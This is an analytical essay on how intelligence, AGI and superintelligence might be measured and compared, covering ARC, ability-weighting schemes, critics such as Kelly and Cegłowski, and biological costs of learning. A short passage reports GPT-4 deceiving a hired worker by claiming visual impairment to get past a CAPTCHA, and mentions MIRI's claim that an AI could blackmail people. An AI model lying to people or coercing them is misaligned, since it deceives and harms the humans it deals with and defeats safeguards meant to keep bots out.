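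Chollet's formula is incomputable and depends on a reference machine for the same reasons as the Legg-Hutter score, but the choice of machine matters less. Ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by about 1,000 in the Legg-Hutter score, while ten extra bits on a 1,000-bit solution change the result of Chollet's formula by a few percent. The choice of tasks and their values matters far more than the choice of machine, and Chollet says that the value of one scope over another is "entirely subjective".

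### Why Chollet wants a human scope

Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run fast also tend to swim and throw well, so a battery of athletic tests would produce a general factor. But the fittest person alive couldn't survive on the surface of Venus. Human bodies are general only within a narrow range of conditions, and Chollet thinks the same is true of human minds.

The travelling salesman problem shows how narrow human ability can be. People are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map. When asked for the *longest* route, they do worse than one of the simplest methods, going to the farthest remaining point each time. The two problems look almost the same, but only the first resembles anything our ancestors had to do. People also struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads and can hardly solve four-dimensional navigation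 puzzles.

Chollet concludes that any measure of intelligence needs a stated scope, and that human tasks are the only scope we can meaningfully assess at present. He also calls a human frame of reference "necessary", but a biologist could choose tasks that matter to crows. His argument shows only that someone must choose a scope and that the human one is the most practical.

He argues for human priors on grounds of fairness. A system that starts with more relevant knowledge needs less experience, and because nobody can measure prior knowledge precisely, he recommends comparing only systems that start with roughly the same knowledge. He takes his list of human priors from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology. According to this theory, people are born with a basic sense of number and geometry, and they innately expect the world to contain solid objects that persist and agents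 that pursue goals. Other primates share much of this knowledge.

### The ARC puzzles

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to put these ideas into practice. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and an unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or to extend a line and make it bounce off an obstacle. The test-taker then sees a new grid and has three attempts to draw its partner with every square correct.

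The puzzles use no words or pictures of real things, so they should require only Core Knowledge. People wrote most of them by hand, because a developer could reverse-engineer a program that generated them. Of the 1,000 original puzzles, 200 were secret, so that developers couldn't prepare for them. Three people with high IQs attempted the puzzles, and every puzzle was solved by at least one of them.

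ARC measures only part of the definition. Its score is the share of puzzles solved, which measures skill. Chollet fixed the amount of experience by giving everyone the same few examples, and suggested that a better test would count how much feedback a test-taker needed. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of attempts at the puzzles, reports that systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. That figure is based on cost, whereas Chollet's formula is based on information.

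Priors, meaning what a system knows before it takes a test, are a bigger problem. Chollet wrote that nobody should use a test like ARC on AI systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes. Language models are trained on much of the internet before they are tested, so by his rule their ARC scores aren't a fair comparison with people.

He also speculated that a machine with human-level performance on ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, but warned that this could prove as wrong as researchers' earlier hopes for chess. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a similar worry, that ARC measures aptitude for only one class of puzzle. GPT-6.2 Astra's results support this worry, since it had a perfect run on the third version of ARC but judged research proposals poorly.

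### Ten abilities at ten percent each

Another approach is to list human abilities and check whether a machine has them. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient at mental work as "a well-educated adult". They took ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human test scores and gave each one 10 percent of the total score.

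| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Both models got zero for storing long-term memories because they couldn't retain anything new from one conversation to the next. In a typical test, the model is asked to summarize a novel draft that the user shared the day before.

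GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on every ability, so its higher rank doesn't depend on the weights, but its total of 57 percent does. If each ability could have 5 to 20 percent of the weight, that total could range from 41 to 75.5 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also say that the total could mislead, since a system that scored 90 percent overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

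The rule for combining the scores matters as much as the weights. Fourati (2025, *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*) objects that a plain average lets a high score in mathematics make up for amnesia. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. A single zero makes the result zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, about a millionth of full marks, and GPT-5 gets 16 percent. That figure depends mostly on the number chosen to replace zeros. Using a thousandth instead would give GPT-5 about 31 percent.

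Fourati's preferred measure averages over a range of rules, from the plain average to one that penalizes low scores more than the geometric mean does. GPT-5 scores 24 percent on this measure and GPT-4 scores 7 percent. Fourati points out that GPT-5 got 10 to 18 percent on the second version of ARC, which is closer to 24 percent than to 58 percent, the plain average in his version of the scores. This is weak support for his measure, because percentages on unrelated tests have no common unit. He is right that some weaknesses hold back everything else, but GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics, reading and writing despite its zero for memory storage.

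### A human list of abilities for machines

Groups of abilities found in people's test scores may not suit machines. A person who had never been able to store a memory couldn't have learned calculus, but GPT-5 learned it during training and lost the ability to store anything new when training ended. "Memory storage" therefore means something different for GPT-5.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that developers hide such gaps with workarounds. For instance, a model can keep a whole body of computer code in its working memory, but this is expensive and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. This is a good reason to test memory, but a weaker reason to test for the form of memory people have, because a user who needs a report next month cares only whether the system remembers what it needs, not how.

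According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues also excluded six physical or sensory abilities from their list, though one standard version of the human model includes them among its 16 broad abilities. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same human model but gives sensorimotor ability half of the total weight. Under that weighting, a system that scored 57 percent on cognitive abilities and had no body would score 28.5 percent overall.

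It isn't clear how a real adult would score. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100 percent represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, including calculus, the Congress of Vienna and keeping a musical beat. Many well-educated adults would score lower, but the table gives no scores for them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), from Google DeepMind, states that existing efforts lack robust comparisons with human performance.

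The scale also has a maximum, so it can measure how far a system is from AGI, but not how far beyond AGI it is. GPT-5 scores 10 out of 10 for mathematics, and a system that routinely proved famous conjectures would get the same.

### Depth, breadth and generality

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already proposed rating AI systems on two dimensions, depth and breadth. Depth is how well a system does a task compared with people. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes their definition of breadth as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target threshold. Breadth is either narrow or general, while depth has six levels, starting with "no AI" and "emerging". According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "competent" system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert"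 the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone.

A grid like this gives only a partial order. For example, it doesn't rank AlphaGo, a narrow virtuoso, against a competent general system. This is an advantage, because ranking them would depend on arbitrary weights. But a general system has to reach its level on "most" tasks, which is too vague when performance varies widely between tasks. A system that performs at expert level on 60 percent of tasks and below the median on the rest is an expert if "most" means more than half, but isn't even competent if it means 90 percent. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the all-or-nothing treatment of breadth and proposed five levels of it.

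In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose measuring only generality, not intelligence. They define generality as a model's expected performance over a distribution of tasks. They also note that the language models with the best ARC scores aren't always the ones people prefer to use. In their view, we don't need to assume that intelligence is a real property inside the model or that a fixed set of tasks will always represent it.

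They imagine engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. A robot prepared only for handball and badminton fails at polo, and an engineer who looks for a single "athletic intelligence" doesn't find it. The engineer who trains a robot for all three sports succeeds, but this engineer had polo on the list from the start. Somebody must still choose the tasks in the distribution and how often each one appears, and those frequencies are weights. Replacing intelligence with generality therefore removes a doubtful claim about causes but doesn't solve the problem of weights.

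Dhar and colleagues also argue that an average isn't enough, because it doesn't distinguish a system that fails only on easy tasks from one that fails only on hard ones. They add a measure of generality, adapted from earlier work by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, that is higher when a system's successes cluster more tightly on a scale of difficulty. On its own, this measure can give a weaker system the higher score. If one system solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, and another solves every task up to difficulty 10, the formula gives the first a generality of about 3.5 and the second about 0.1, although the second can solve everything the first can and much more. The measure may help show whether a system's failures are predictable, but it can't replace a measure of ability.

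### Rating tasks instead of test-takers

IQ and the general factor depend on who else takes the test. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) avoid this by rating the tasks. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, or modelling other people's minds. Level 0 means the question makes no such demand, and the top category, "5+", has no upper limit. In one well-known puzzle, a child has to work out that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, because she didn't see Anne move it. That puzzle might be at level 4 for modelling minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

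The method works as follows:

1. Rate every question on all 18 scales. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o do this for 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with a consensus of five people.
2. Give the questions to a model.
3. For each scale, select the questions on which that demand is the highest, and plot the model's success rate at each level.
4. Fit an S-shaped curve to the results. The model's ability is the level at which it has a 50 percent chance of success.

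This method gives the language model Llama 3.1 405B an ability score of 4.3 in natural science. Its average accuracy on the relevant questions was 62 percent. If the test included hundreds of extra copies of the hardest questions, the model's accuracy would drop below 40 percent, but its ability score would still be 4.3. The ability score also stays the same when new models come out.

These abilities can explain particular failures. A model with a logical reasoning ability of 2 will probably fail a question that requires 4, however much science it knows. Zhou and colleagues found that the ratings predicted success on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks better than the alternatives they tried.

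The scales don't depend on a population of test-takers, but they still depend on people. Zhou and colleagues based them on a list of abilities drawn from human psychology, animal research and AI, and required that humans be able to understand them. People also wrote the descriptions of each level. One scale, called volume, rises with the logarithm of the time that a fully competent human would need. Another measures how unlikely a question is to have appeared on the internet or in textbooks and tests. GPT-4o, which did the rating, also learned from human writing.

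A scale based on humans can still be useful if it predicts something about systems that aren't human. The Fahrenheit scale had human body temperature as one of its early reference points, and it works for stars. Zhou and colleagues have shown that their scales have this predictive power for 15 language models, but those models learned from human text and may find things hard for reasons similar to people's. Nobody has shown the same for an octopus, or for an AI system trained without human data. The method also produces 18 separate abilities, so anyone who wants an overall ranking will still have to weight them.

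### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis disagreed publicly about whether humans have general intelligence. LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, holds that human intelligence is specialised and seems general only because we can't see what we are missing. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

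*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-authored, presents the dispute from his side. It describes universal intelligence as what the Legg-Hutter score measures. Hassabis, who called brains "extremely general", uses "general intelligence" to mean that a brain, like a general-purpose computer, could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data.

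Goldfeder and colleagues answer that humans have neither kind of intelligence. Real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, loses to programs that aren't especially hard to write. They conclude that people are bad at chess, and that Carlsen is bad at it too, though much less so than other people.

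The point about possible problems is correct, but it applies to machines as well as humans. Suppose a panel has 50 switches and a light that is on for some settings and off for others, with no pattern. There are about 10¹⁵ settings, so a person who memorised one every second would need 36 million years to learn them all. With 100 switches, a computer that memorised a billion settings a second would need 40 trillion years. If failing at such tasks makes people specialised, every machine anyone will ever build is specialised too, including any superintelligence.

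Hassabis's argument has the opposite weakness, because it counts almost every computer as extremely general. A person with unlimited time and paper could carry out any computer program by hand, but a 1980s home computer with unlimited memory could run any program too. His standard therefore can't explain what is special about brains.

Much of the disagreement is about what the word "general" means. Hassabis doesn't need to claim that a real brain could learn 10¹⁵ random settings in a lifetime, and Goldfeder and colleagues say that people can do or quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things". Chollet described the same facts in 2019, when he called human intelligence general only "in a limited sense", and he concluded that AI researchers should measure progress against humans. LeCun and his co-authors start from almost the same premise and conclude that they shouldn't. The remaining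 dispute is over whether human breadth is the right target, and whether one broad system or many specialists will get the best results.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different target, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI system could learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They measure SAI by how quickly a system learns new skills. The system doesn't have to be good at everything at once, which they think makes SAI more realistic than AGI.

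The proposal still refers to humans, since its first requirement is that a machine beat them at everything they do. This requirement is close to Good's ultraintelligent machine, except that here the machine may learn each task first. The second requirement depends on which tasks are useful, but Goldfeder and colleagues say they haven't defined utility precisely and leave the question to others, so the weights are still undecided.

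Speed of learning doesn't provide a single scale either. One system might learn chess in an hour and contract law in a year, and another the reverse. Speed could also be measured in hours, examples or computing power. And a system that learns quickly but stops improving early could score higher than a slower one that ends up much more skilled. Chollet addresses this last problem by comparing systems only at a fixed level of skill.

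The case for specialists rests partly on the no-free-lunch theorem, which Goldfeder and colleagues take to show that true generality is impossible. The theorem supports this only if all possible problems count equally, and people care about very few of them. Their practical evidence is better. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, succeeded because its designers built it for that one job. Training a model on several tasks can also make it worse at each if the tasks compete for the same parameters. But Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that shared training can improve the model when the tasks have something in common, as many language tasks do.

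Goldfeder and colleagues' slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the AI that folds our laundry. Developers could test this by giving a specialist and a broad system the same amount of computing power and comparing them at the specialist's own task. Even a win for the broad system might not settle the argument, because many large models already send different inputs to different sets of parameters. Goldfeder and colleagues count this as specialisation, but a user would see one system that does both jobs.

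## Whether "smarter than humans" needs a single scale

LeCun and his co-authors doubt that any mind is truly general, but they still want to build machines that can learn to beat people at every human task. Other critics think that the lack of a single scale undermines the whole idea of superintelligence. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Calling a machine "smarter than humans" presupposes one scale that ranks all minds.
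2. Intelligence has many dimensions, and no such scale exists.
3. So "smarter than humans" is meaningless, or at least no machine will ever be smarter than humans.

The two conclusions don't fit together well. If the phrase meant nothing, predicting that no machine will ever deserve it would mean nothing either.

Abilities correlate strongly among people and among AI models, but nobody has found a natural scale that ranks every kind of mind. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether superintelligence needs such a scale.

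### Kelly, Davis and Cegłowski

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) gives the boldest version in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He complains that people think of intelligence like loudness, as a single quantity that rises from small animals to geniuses to superintelligence. If that were right, we could rank an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a blue whale by intelligence, but nobody has a measurement that does this. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, but is dim in other ways. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept, and that AI will be different from us rather than above us.

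Kelly also predicts that AI systems will exceed us in many dimensions but that "no one entity will do all we do better". This prediction makes sense only if we can compare machines with people. He supports it by noting that after 200 years of industry, machines as a class can outrun and outlift any person, but no one machine beats an average person at everything physical.

His later essays make more such comparisons, none of which needs an overall scale. In *The Periodic Table of Cognition*, he likens intelligence to water, which people took for an element until they learned to split it, and offers a provisional list of 49 cognitive elements that he drew up with ChatGPT. In *Three Modes of Cognition*, he writes that by February 2026 language models were far better than humans at reasoning from book knowledge, but had a poor grasp of the physical world and couldn't learn on the job.

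Ernest Davis (2014), a computer scientist at New York University, makes a narrower objection in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book. He thinks Bostrom's argument depends on treating intelligence as a single dimension, especially the expectation that AI will go quickly from human to superhuman level, though he expects Bostrom to call this a simplification. We can measure a brain's size or a computer's speed, but we don't know how either relates to intelligence. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis asks what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse, since elephants have far bigger brains than mice but no special power over them.

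Davis questions how fast machines will improve and how much power they will gain. His doubts don't show that a machine couldn't be smarter than us, and he calls general AI potentially dangerous.

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski (2016) makes an "Argument From Wooly Definitions" in his talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He says "general intelligence" can mean human-like reasoning, skill at designing AI, understanding of human behaviour, proficiency with language or accurate prediction, depending on the context. He is especially suspicious of the idea that intelligence is like processor speed, so that a smart enough machine could emulate any lesser mind, however differently that mind works. He adds that we can define intelligence only by pointing to ourselves, so we don't know whether anyone could maximise it or whether more of it would have drawbacks. His argument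 gives a reason for doubt but doesn't prove that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel are more careful. They want to abandon the standard sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence, but they don't claim that machines can't surpass us. They think a system with a mixture of superhuman strengths and subhuman weaknesses is much likelier than one that beats us at virtually everything. That is a claim about probability, so it could be right even if "smarter than humans" is meaningful.

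### Savant systems and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024), Schneider describes language models as *savant systems*, meaning AI with some abilities far beyond ours and some serious deficits. A chatbot can write a ten-page paper in seconds and has learned from much of the internet, while a person can hold only about three to seven items in working memory. But chatbots also make up facts, tend to agree with what the user already believes, and sometimes behave erratically in ways that most adults don't. Schneider uses *hyperintelligence* as a term for both savant systems and superintelligence.

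Schneider uses *strict AGI* to mean a system that performs like a normal human on cognitive tasks. Developers would have to make today's chatbots worse at many things to meet this standard, and they have no reason to do so. A savant system could therefore overcome its deficits and become superintelligent without ever resembling a person. If she is right, anyone waiting for humanlike AI as a warning sign may never see it.

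Chilson and Schwitzgebel call typical human intelligence *familiar* and AI's intelligence *strange*. A mind is strange to the extent that it differs from ours, regardless of how capable it is. Octopuses are stranger to us than dogs are, but they need to find food and mates as we do, and a language model does not. A system that gives the same answers as a person but reaches them in a different way is familiar on the outside and strange on the inside.

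Researchers can, for example, alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-recognition program mislabels it. In a 2019 study, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that such programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite this study in response to the many critics who have taken the errors as proof that the programs understand nothing.

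*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a paper on the ways language models might have alien minds, points out that we could still compare an AI with people on reasoning, planning or learning even if it were radically non-human.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect mixed profiles to last because AI's architecture differs from the brain's and limits in data and training make it unlikely to reproduce every human ability. Schneider suggests that language models may by nature make things up, because they extrapolate from patterns, though she thinks combining them with other methods might overcome this. Kelly appeals to an engineering maxim that nobody can optimise every dimension at once.

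These are good reasons to expect AI to stay different from us, but weaker reasons to expect it to stay worse than us at something. A pocket calculator works nothing like a brain, yet people can't beat it at any kind of long multiplication. Kelly's maxim about trade-offs applies when resources are fixed. Suppose skill at a task equals the resources devoted to it, and a person spreads 10 units evenly over ten tasks. A machine with 100 units could put 10 into each task and be ten times as good at all of them. A specialist that put all 100 units into one task would beat this machine at that task, but the machine would still beat the person at all ten.

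Recent results suggest that weaknesses can disappear quickly, but not all at once. AI went from failing the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles to a perfect run within months, but the model that achieved it still judged research proposals poorly. AI will probably have some weaknesses for a while yet, but this is a forecast about engineering, and intelligence having many dimensions doesn't guarantee it.

### Being better at everything

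If a machine were better than people at every task, we could call it smarter without choosing a scale or deciding how much each task counts. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, makes the point with baseball. Playing centre field takes running, throwing, and hitting with accuracy and power. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than the post's author at all of these, and is therefore better at playing centre field. The post adds that superintelligence could exist even if all of Kelly's objections were true.

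Dominance also works when the scores are of different types and so are very hard to combine. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, discuss a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya, who proved that no method of combining ordinal, interval and ratio scales can satisfy a set of plausible conditions. They think her theorem relies on too strict a view of measurement. But we don't need to settle whether they are right to compare a person with a machine that solves puzzles in less time, gets higher test scores and writes essays that judges prefer, because the machine is ahead on all three measures.

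Even without dominance, a comparison across many dimensions can be meaningful. In *Multidimensional Adjectives*, D'Ambrosio and Hedden compare the health of Bill, who has great muscles and joints but a mediocre heart, with that of a long line of women. The women's muscles and joints are all somewhat worse than his, and their hearts get slightly better from one woman to the next. The first woman is less healthy than Bill and the last is healthier, but there is no clear point where the answer changes. D'Ambrosio and Hedden are inclined to say that every woman is either at least as healthy as Bill or less healthy, but that it is sometimes indeterminate which. Some philosophers say instead that there is no ranking between Bill and the women in the middle. Both views allow clear answers at the ends of the line.

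Scott Alexander makes the same point about strength in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). The boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, even if there is no answer to whether he is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger. Grip strength in one hand correlates with grip strength in the other at 0.76, and verbal and math scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, correlate at 0.72. Alexander concludes that "intelligence" is a useful word in the same way that "strength" is.

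The psychologist Steven Pinker took Kelly's side in a debate that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) published as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* Pinker called "general intelligence" meaningless, arguing that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. Aaronson admitted that he couldn't define superintelligence, but gave the example of a simulation of Einstein that thinks a thousand times faster. He said that, given the physics Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours.

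Pinker objected that in many areas Einstein was "no Einstein". For example, he was weak on quantum physics and thought that only a world government could save humanity. But a fast Einstein would still dominate the original, since it could do everything he could, only sooner. The objection matters more if we compare the machine with everyone alive, and Aaronson answers by adding fast versions of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and others.

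Pinker's better objection is that science needs experiments, which would take as long as ever, so making scientists think a thousand times faster would speed up science by less than that. The fast Einstein would be smarter than the original, but we couldn't predict from his speed how much more he would achieve.

Davis similarly says that a slower machine can do anything a faster one can if we are willing to wait. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, replies in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015) that saving time is itself a powerful ability. MIRI calculates that a machine a million times faster than a human scientist would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour, but concedes that needing to build a new particle accelerator could delay it.

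MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* distinguishes vague words from words that change their meaning partway through an argument. Arguments about AI risk use some vague terms, but MIRI thinks these arguments work just as well without the phrase "general intelligence". People can build submarines, particle accelerators and medicines, although evolution gave us no separate brain module for each. Some problem-solving abilities must therefore be useful in many fields, and a machine with better versions of them would have an advantage in planning and technology. This argument requires only that some abilities be broadly useful, not that intelligence have a single scale.

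MIRI also says it knows of no case where Bostrom's argument depends on using a word in two senses. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the standard argument for existential risk does this with "intelligence". They say the prediction of superintelligence relies on "general intelligence", while the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal, relies on "instrumental intelligence". In a reply, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) accepts that their version of the argument captures an important part of how many researchers think. If Müller and Cannon are right, the flaw concerns which goals a very capable machine could have. It would remain even if intelligence had a perfect scale, so it doesn't support Kelly.

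### How many domains are "virtually all"?

Strict dominance is a simple answer to Kelly, but it is too demanding to explain how we normally compare minds. Humans don't strictly dominate squirrels, because squirrels are better at remembering where they put acorns, yet few people would hesitate to call humans smarter.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on a weaker comparison in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree with critics such as Davis that intelligence isn't a single quantity, but point out that this is true of animals too, yet "humans are able to blow chimpanzees out of the water". A similar gap could open between AI and us. Alexander adds that people aren't smarter than chimpanzees in every way, so a machine wouldn't have to be smarter than us in every way for the comparison to fit.

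Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains of interest" allows for such exceptions, but whether a machine qualifies then depends on how we count domains. Suppose a machine beats people in 19 out of 20 domains, all except judging research. That is 95 percent, which sounds like "virtually all." If someone counts judging research in each of 20 fields as a separate domain, the same machine, with the same abilities, leads in only 19 out of 39 domains, or 49 percent.

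Dominance depends on the list of tasks. A machine might beat people at science as a whole but lose at choosing which experiment to run, so dividing science into smaller tasks could end its dominance. A long enough list would certainly end it. If one of the tasks is to say what Maria honestly thinks of a painting, Maria will always be at least as good as any machine, and usually better. A reader commenting on the CITP post raises a related concern that, although we know which skills make up centre fielding, we may not know which ones make up intelligence.

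The counting problem makes little difference when the gap is large. Someone would have to fill the list with the few things chimpanzees do better to rank them above people, and the bias would be obvious. The problem matters much more for a machine that is superhuman in most fields but poor in several important ones. Such a machine could be superintelligent by one reasonable list and not by another, and no further fact would determine which list was right. Forecasters can avoid the problem by publishing their list in advance, though others may still think they chose the wrong one.

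### Competing with a jagged profile

Much of the interest in superintelligence comes from what it could do to us or for us. A system can outcompete people without being better than any one person at every ability. Whether it does depends on how much its weaknesses hold it back.

Suppose a project has ten steps and fails if any step fails. A machine has a 99 percent chance of success at nine steps but only a 20 percent chance at the tenth. A person has a 90 percent chance at every step. Working alone, the machine completes the project 18 percent of the time and the person 35 percent, even though the machine is better at nine of the ten steps. But if the machine can hire the person for the tenth step, its success rate rises to 82 percent.

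Schneider mentions a real case in which GPT-4 hired a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and told the person that it was visually impaired.

Cegłowski doubts that intelligence gives this much power. He says that Stephen Hawking could never have talked a cat into a carrier, however well he understood cats, and that in the 1930s Australian soldiers with machine guns lost a "war" against emus. MIRI replies that an AI with an internet connection could hire someone to catch the cat, and that people are much easier to persuade, employ or blackmail than cats. MIRI also argues that repeated contests favour the smarter side. For example, people used to fight rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control.

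Hiring help works only if the missing skill is for sale and the system can detect that it needs it. A machine that can't recognise its own mistakes can't detect when it needs help. People who could do the step it is bad at might also refuse or charge a lot. And if other people can use the same machine, only those who work without it will lose out.

A group of machines can also outperform a person on every task when no single machine does. If one system scores 9 and 2 on two tasks, and another scores 2 and 9, a person who scores 6 on both beats each system on one task. But the pair scores 9 on both, as long as each task goes to the system that is better at it. In an interview with Eric Markowitz, Schneider predicted that superintelligence would come from savant systems linking up in this way, and said that losing control of such a group was far more plausible than a single AI going rogue.

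This makes Kelly's claim that no one machine will beat us at everything less reassuring. No one machine could do everything a horse does, but cars, lorries and tractors together replaced most working horses.

### What the argument does establish

Even without a single scale, "smarter than humans" can still have a meaning, and machines could still become smarter than us. But common claims such as "This AI has 80 percent of human intelligence" mean nothing without a list of tasks and a way to combine the scores. There may also be no particular day when machines overtake us. The CITP post predicts that they will pass us gradually, in more and more dimensions.

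A system can be strong in one ability and weak in another, which also limits what we can learn from a single test. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the example of a program that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle. If all abilities rose and fell together, that mistake would be good evidence that the program was far below our level. Since they don't have to, it shows only that the program has a blind spot. People have blind spots too, and we don't treat optical illusions as proof that humans lack general intelligence. Equally, a brilliant score on an IQ test doesn't show that a machine can do anything else.

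AI sceptics tend to make the first mistake and enthusiasts the second. The sceptics' mistake is probably worse for safety, because a system that fails at something a child can do may already be far better than us at something that matters more.

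## Whether more capable systems are less stable

Machines could become smarter than us even if intelligence has no single scale, but they might also become less stable. Some researchers expect AI systems to behave in more erratic and self-defeating ways as they become more capable. If they are right, a superintelligence might be more likely to blunder than to carry out a long and careful plan against us.

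### What learning costs a fly

The best evidence that mental ability has drawbacks comes from breeding experiments. In 2002 the biologists Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki reported an experiment in which they let fruit flies lay eggs on two fruit jellies, one containing bitter quinine. A few hours later they offered the flies both jellies without the quinine, and bred the next generation from eggs laid on the jelly that hadn't been bitter. Within 15 generations, the flies had become much better at avoiding the jelly that had tasted bad.

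*Learning ability and longevity* (Burger, Kolß and colleagues, 2008) reports that flies bred for learning had lifespans 15 percent shorter on average than unselected flies. Flies bred for long life learned almost 40 percent worse than normal when young, though the difference disappeared with age. Because the trade-off appears in both directions, it is less likely to be an accident of one breeding line.

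Breeding guppies for larger brains also had drawbacks. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred the fish for two generations, producing a difference of about 9 percent in relative brain size. The large-brained females did better on a test of telling two symbols from four, but the large-brained fish had smaller guts and 19 percent fewer offspring. The biologists Healy and Rowe disputed that the test showed a link between larger brains and better learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues defended that interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013). In a later experiment, reported in *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, guppies spent five months in artificial streams with a predatory fish. Survival was 13.5 percent higher among large-brained females than among small-brained ones, but brain size made no clear difference to males.

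Results in other species are mixed. *The quick are the dead* found that pheasants that were slow to reverse a learned association survived longer in the wild. It also describes male worms bred to learn smells, which were less active and less likely to survive but sired more offspring. *What are the costs of learning?* reports almost no cost in a parasitic wasp. Wasps bred for fast learning lived as long as the others and laid as many eggs. The only sign of a cost was that their descendants gradually lost the ability once the researchers stopped selecting for it.

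Better learning therefore often comes with drawbacks, but their size varies a lot. These drawbacks also don't show instability, since a fly that learns well but dies young isn't behaving erratically.

### Why evolution hasn't already done it

The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig (2011) apply this thinking to people in *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* They argue that human minds balance competing demands, so more of a mental ability isn't always better. Stimulant drugs, for instance, can help people who struggle to concentrate but make people who already concentrate well perform worse. An improvement can also harm something else. A stronger memory can cause suffering, as in post-traumatic stress disorder, where people can't stop remembering.

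Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg had already turned this into a test for proposed enhancements in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009). If a change would really be an improvement, why haven't we already evolved that way? They accept three kinds of answer:

- *The trade-offs have changed.* A hungrier brain was dangerous when food was scarce, but it matters little to someone who lives near a supermarket.
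- *Evolution selects for something we don't value.* It favours traits that leave more descendants, even if they make people less happy or less wise.
- *Evolution couldn't get there.* It works by small steps, each of which has to survive, so it can't scrap a design and start again.

All three answers apply to machines. Most of the drawbacks that biologists found in flies and guppies, such as smaller guts and fewer offspring, would for a data centre become higher spending on electricity. Engineers can also discard a design that doesn't work. That evolution stopped at human intelligence is therefore weak evidence that machines will hit a similar limit.

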